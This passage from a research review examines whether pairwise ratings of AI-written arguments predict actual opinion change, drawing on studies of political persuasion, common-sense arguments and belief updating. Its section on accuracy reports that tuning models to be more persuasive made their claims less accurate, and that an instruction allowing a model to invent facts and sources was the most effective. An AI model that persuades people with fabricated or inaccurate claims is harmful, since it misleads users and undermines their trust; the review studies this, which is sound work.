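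In the largest of these experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and were meant to move the person towards a particular position. Hackenburg and colleagues then compared people's final opinions, on a 100-point scale, with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

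They also gave some people a 200-word message to read instead, which is closer to the texts in pairwise studies. Conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points more than its message did, or 41% more, so the message must have moved them by about 7 points and the conversation by about 10. For GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.6 points, or 52%, which again puts the message at about 7. A vote on two written messages can't measure the extra effect of answering a particular person's objections.

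Researchers can also use measured changes of opinion to guide a model directly. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would shift someone's view, then used it to choose among at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This increased the shift in opinion by 2.3 points for open-weight models, but only 0.6 for models that commercial developers had already trained heavily. The plastics study did something similar with a model judge's preferences, but did not measure whether the winning arguments changed anyone's opinion.

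### More persuasive and less accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Giving the listener facts and evidence was the most effective, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to moral values did worse than this basic instruction.

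When Breum and colleagues asked people which argument was more convincing, arguments built on knowledge clearly won, although they were not the most effective with the simulated skeptic. Informative arguments therefore did well both in people's votes and in measured changes of opinion. However, the two studies used different arguments, topics and models, and their agreement about a broad strategy is little evidence that the preferred argument in any single pair would change more minds.

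Strategies that put more checkable claims into a conversation also tended to persuade more, with an average correlation of 0.76. This correlation compares strategies rather than people, so it avoids O'Keefe's objection. But the estimate is imprecise because there were so few strategies to compare. Its 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99, even though tens of thousands of people took part.

Hackenburg and colleagues then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims, using language models and professional fact-checkers. Training methods and instructions that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. When told to use information, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, too many for a listener to verify in nine minutes. Under other instructions, it made fewer than 10.

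The false claims may not be what persuaded readers. A model that makes more claims may simply make more mistakes, and the same number of true claims might have worked just as well. In the Anthropic experiment, the most effective of the four instructions overall was the one that allowed the model to invent facts, statistics and sources, but this doesn't show that the inventions made the arguments more persuasive either. Whatever persuaded them, readers changed their views after reading these arguments, so a change of opinion is no more a sign of accuracy than a vote is.

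### Arguments about common sense

In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) tested whether model-written arguments can shift judgments that people should be able to make by themselves. They took 100 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, from two collections of common-sense questions. One question asks where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the right answer is the bedroom. For each answer, GPT-4o wrote one argument for it and one against it. Its argument against the bedroom was that people in many households share bedrooms, so it's hard to be private there.

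Five people rated each answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely) after reading the argument for it, five after reading the argument against it, and five after reading both. Ratings without any argument came from an earlier study. The table gives the averages for the 50 questions about social situations.

| Arguments shown | Right answer | Wrong answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.10 | 2.34 | 1.76 |
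| For the answer | 3.84 | 2.81 | 1.03 |
| Against the answer | 2.72 | 1.85 | 0.87 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 0.97 |

Every kind of argument narrowed the gap between the ratings of right and wrong answers. The same happened with the 50 general-knowledge questions, where the gap fell from 1.94 to between 1.05 and 1.46. An argument against the right answer lowered that answer's rating by more than a point.

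Arguments for right answers also lowered those answers' ratings. Palta and colleagues suggest that people don't expect anyone to argue for the obvious. When a model explains that an obvious answer is "plausible", they may conclude that it is only plausible and rate it lower.

Without a control group, the new study can't rule out that its participants were less willing to use the ends of the scale than those in the earlier study, which would pull high ratings down and low ratings up. This difference can't explain the whole pattern, because arguments against wrong answers lowered ratings that were already low. The safest comparison uses only the new ratings. Among the social questions, people who read an argument for an answer rated it about one point higher than people who read an argument against it, whether the answer was right or wrong.

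Palta and colleagues came close to testing whether preferred arguments have more effect. To decide which model should write the arguments, they had four people compare explanations by four models and choose the most believable one that best made its case. GPT-4o got the most votes, although the voters found the explanations quite similar. The main study used only GPT-4o's arguments, so it did not test whether the other models' arguments would have shifted the ratings less.

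The length of an argument had almost no relationship with how far ratings moved. In the 2016 web arguments, by contrast, voters usually preferred the longer text. This contrast may not reflect a difference between preference and influence, because GPT-4o's explanations probably varied much less in length than the web posts did.

### Both measures on the same arguments

Few studies measure both perceived persuasiveness and attitude change for the same model-written arguments, and none of those above can show how often the winner of a pairwise vote also changes more minds. Some research on model-written text still relies on ratings alone. *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (2026), for example, compares replies to hate speech by how effective people think they are. Schoenegger and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive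 Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, mention a study in which people rated GPT-3's messages about vaccines as more effective than those of a public health authority. If O'Keefe's 58% applied there, the ratings would be weak evidence that GPT-3's messages would lead to more vaccinations.

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) comes closest. It recorded whether people switched to a different belief after reading an AI's response, how far their belief shifted, and how much they thought the AI had influenced them. More detailed responses raised all three. Only responses with medium confidence significantly increased the number of people who switched, but people felt that medium and high confidence had influenced them about equally.

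So readers may not notice when a very confident tone puts them off. The evidence for this is limited, because a significant result for one tone and a nonsignificant result for another don't prove that the tones differ in effect. People also rated how influenced they felt instead of comparing two texts, and they may know more about their reaction to one text than about which of two is better.

*Just the Facts* (2026) studied conversations with an AI about conspiracy theories. It asked the 584 people whose belief had fallen what they found persuasive, and 474 whose belief had stayed the same or risen what they found unpersuasive. Among those whose belief fell by 20 points or less, 22% included a criticism of the AI in their answer, compared with 6% of those whose belief fell further. People's opinion of the conversation was therefore correlated with the change in their belief. But this is again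 a pattern across people, and the question each person received assumed that the AI had persuaded them or had failed to. The choice blindness experiments suggest that many people would write a sensible answer to either version.

Model judges are a poor substitute for asking people whether an argument changed their minds. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used a forum where the person who posts an opinion says whether a reply has changed it. The models' judgments about the replies agreed only slightly with these reports (Cohen's kappa between 0.08 and 0.18). Durmus and colleagues had also tried replacing their human readers with models, but the models' scores didn't correlate well with people's.

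A direct test would use a set of arguments for the same claim and two separate groups of people. One group would compare the arguments in pairs. Each person in the other group would rate the claim before and after reading one argument. The researcher would then correlate each argument's Bradley-Terry score from the first group with the average change in ratings it produced in the second. The groups should be separate because picking a winner may itself change a person's opinion.

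### The cost and limits of measuring attitudes

The second group would have to be very large. A researcher needs about 390 readers per argument to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between two arguments. If the analysis also uses readers' opinions from before reading, and these correlate at 0.8 with their opinions afterwards, about 140 readers per argument are enough. Detecting a difference half as large would still take about 560. The plastics study got a fairly stable vote on each pair from 58 people, who judged ten pairs each. Much of the appeal of pairwise judgments is that they need fewer readers.

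Most experiments also stop a few minutes after the argument. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again after a month and found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained, so an original effect of about ten points would have shrunk to about four. This is good evidence that participants hadn't merely been polite, since they had much less reason to please the researchers a month later. Ranking arguments by their immediate effect could also give a different order from ranking them by their lasting effect.

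The experiments on political opinions used models weaker than newer ones. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI is now more persuasive than human experts in written conversation. Stronger models may produce larger effects, which would be easier to measure, but the models may also differ less from each other.

A changed opinion may not lead to changed behaviour, but the evidence for this link is much better than the evidence for ratings. *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response* describes another review by O'Keefe, which covered 317 studies that compared two messages. The message with the larger effect on attitudes also had the larger effect on behaviour in 49 of 60 comparisons (82%). For intentions, such as planning to get a vaccination, the two matched in 102 of 109 (94%).

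These percentages can be turned into correlations between messages. If the effects of messages follow a normal distribution, two measures with a correlation of r pick the same winner with probability

½ + arcsin(r) / π

A match of 82% then corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85, and the 58% for perceived persuasiveness corresponds to about 0.25. Part of the gap may be because a study usually measures attitudes and behaviour in the same people. If one message happens to reach a more willing group, it will score higher on both measures.
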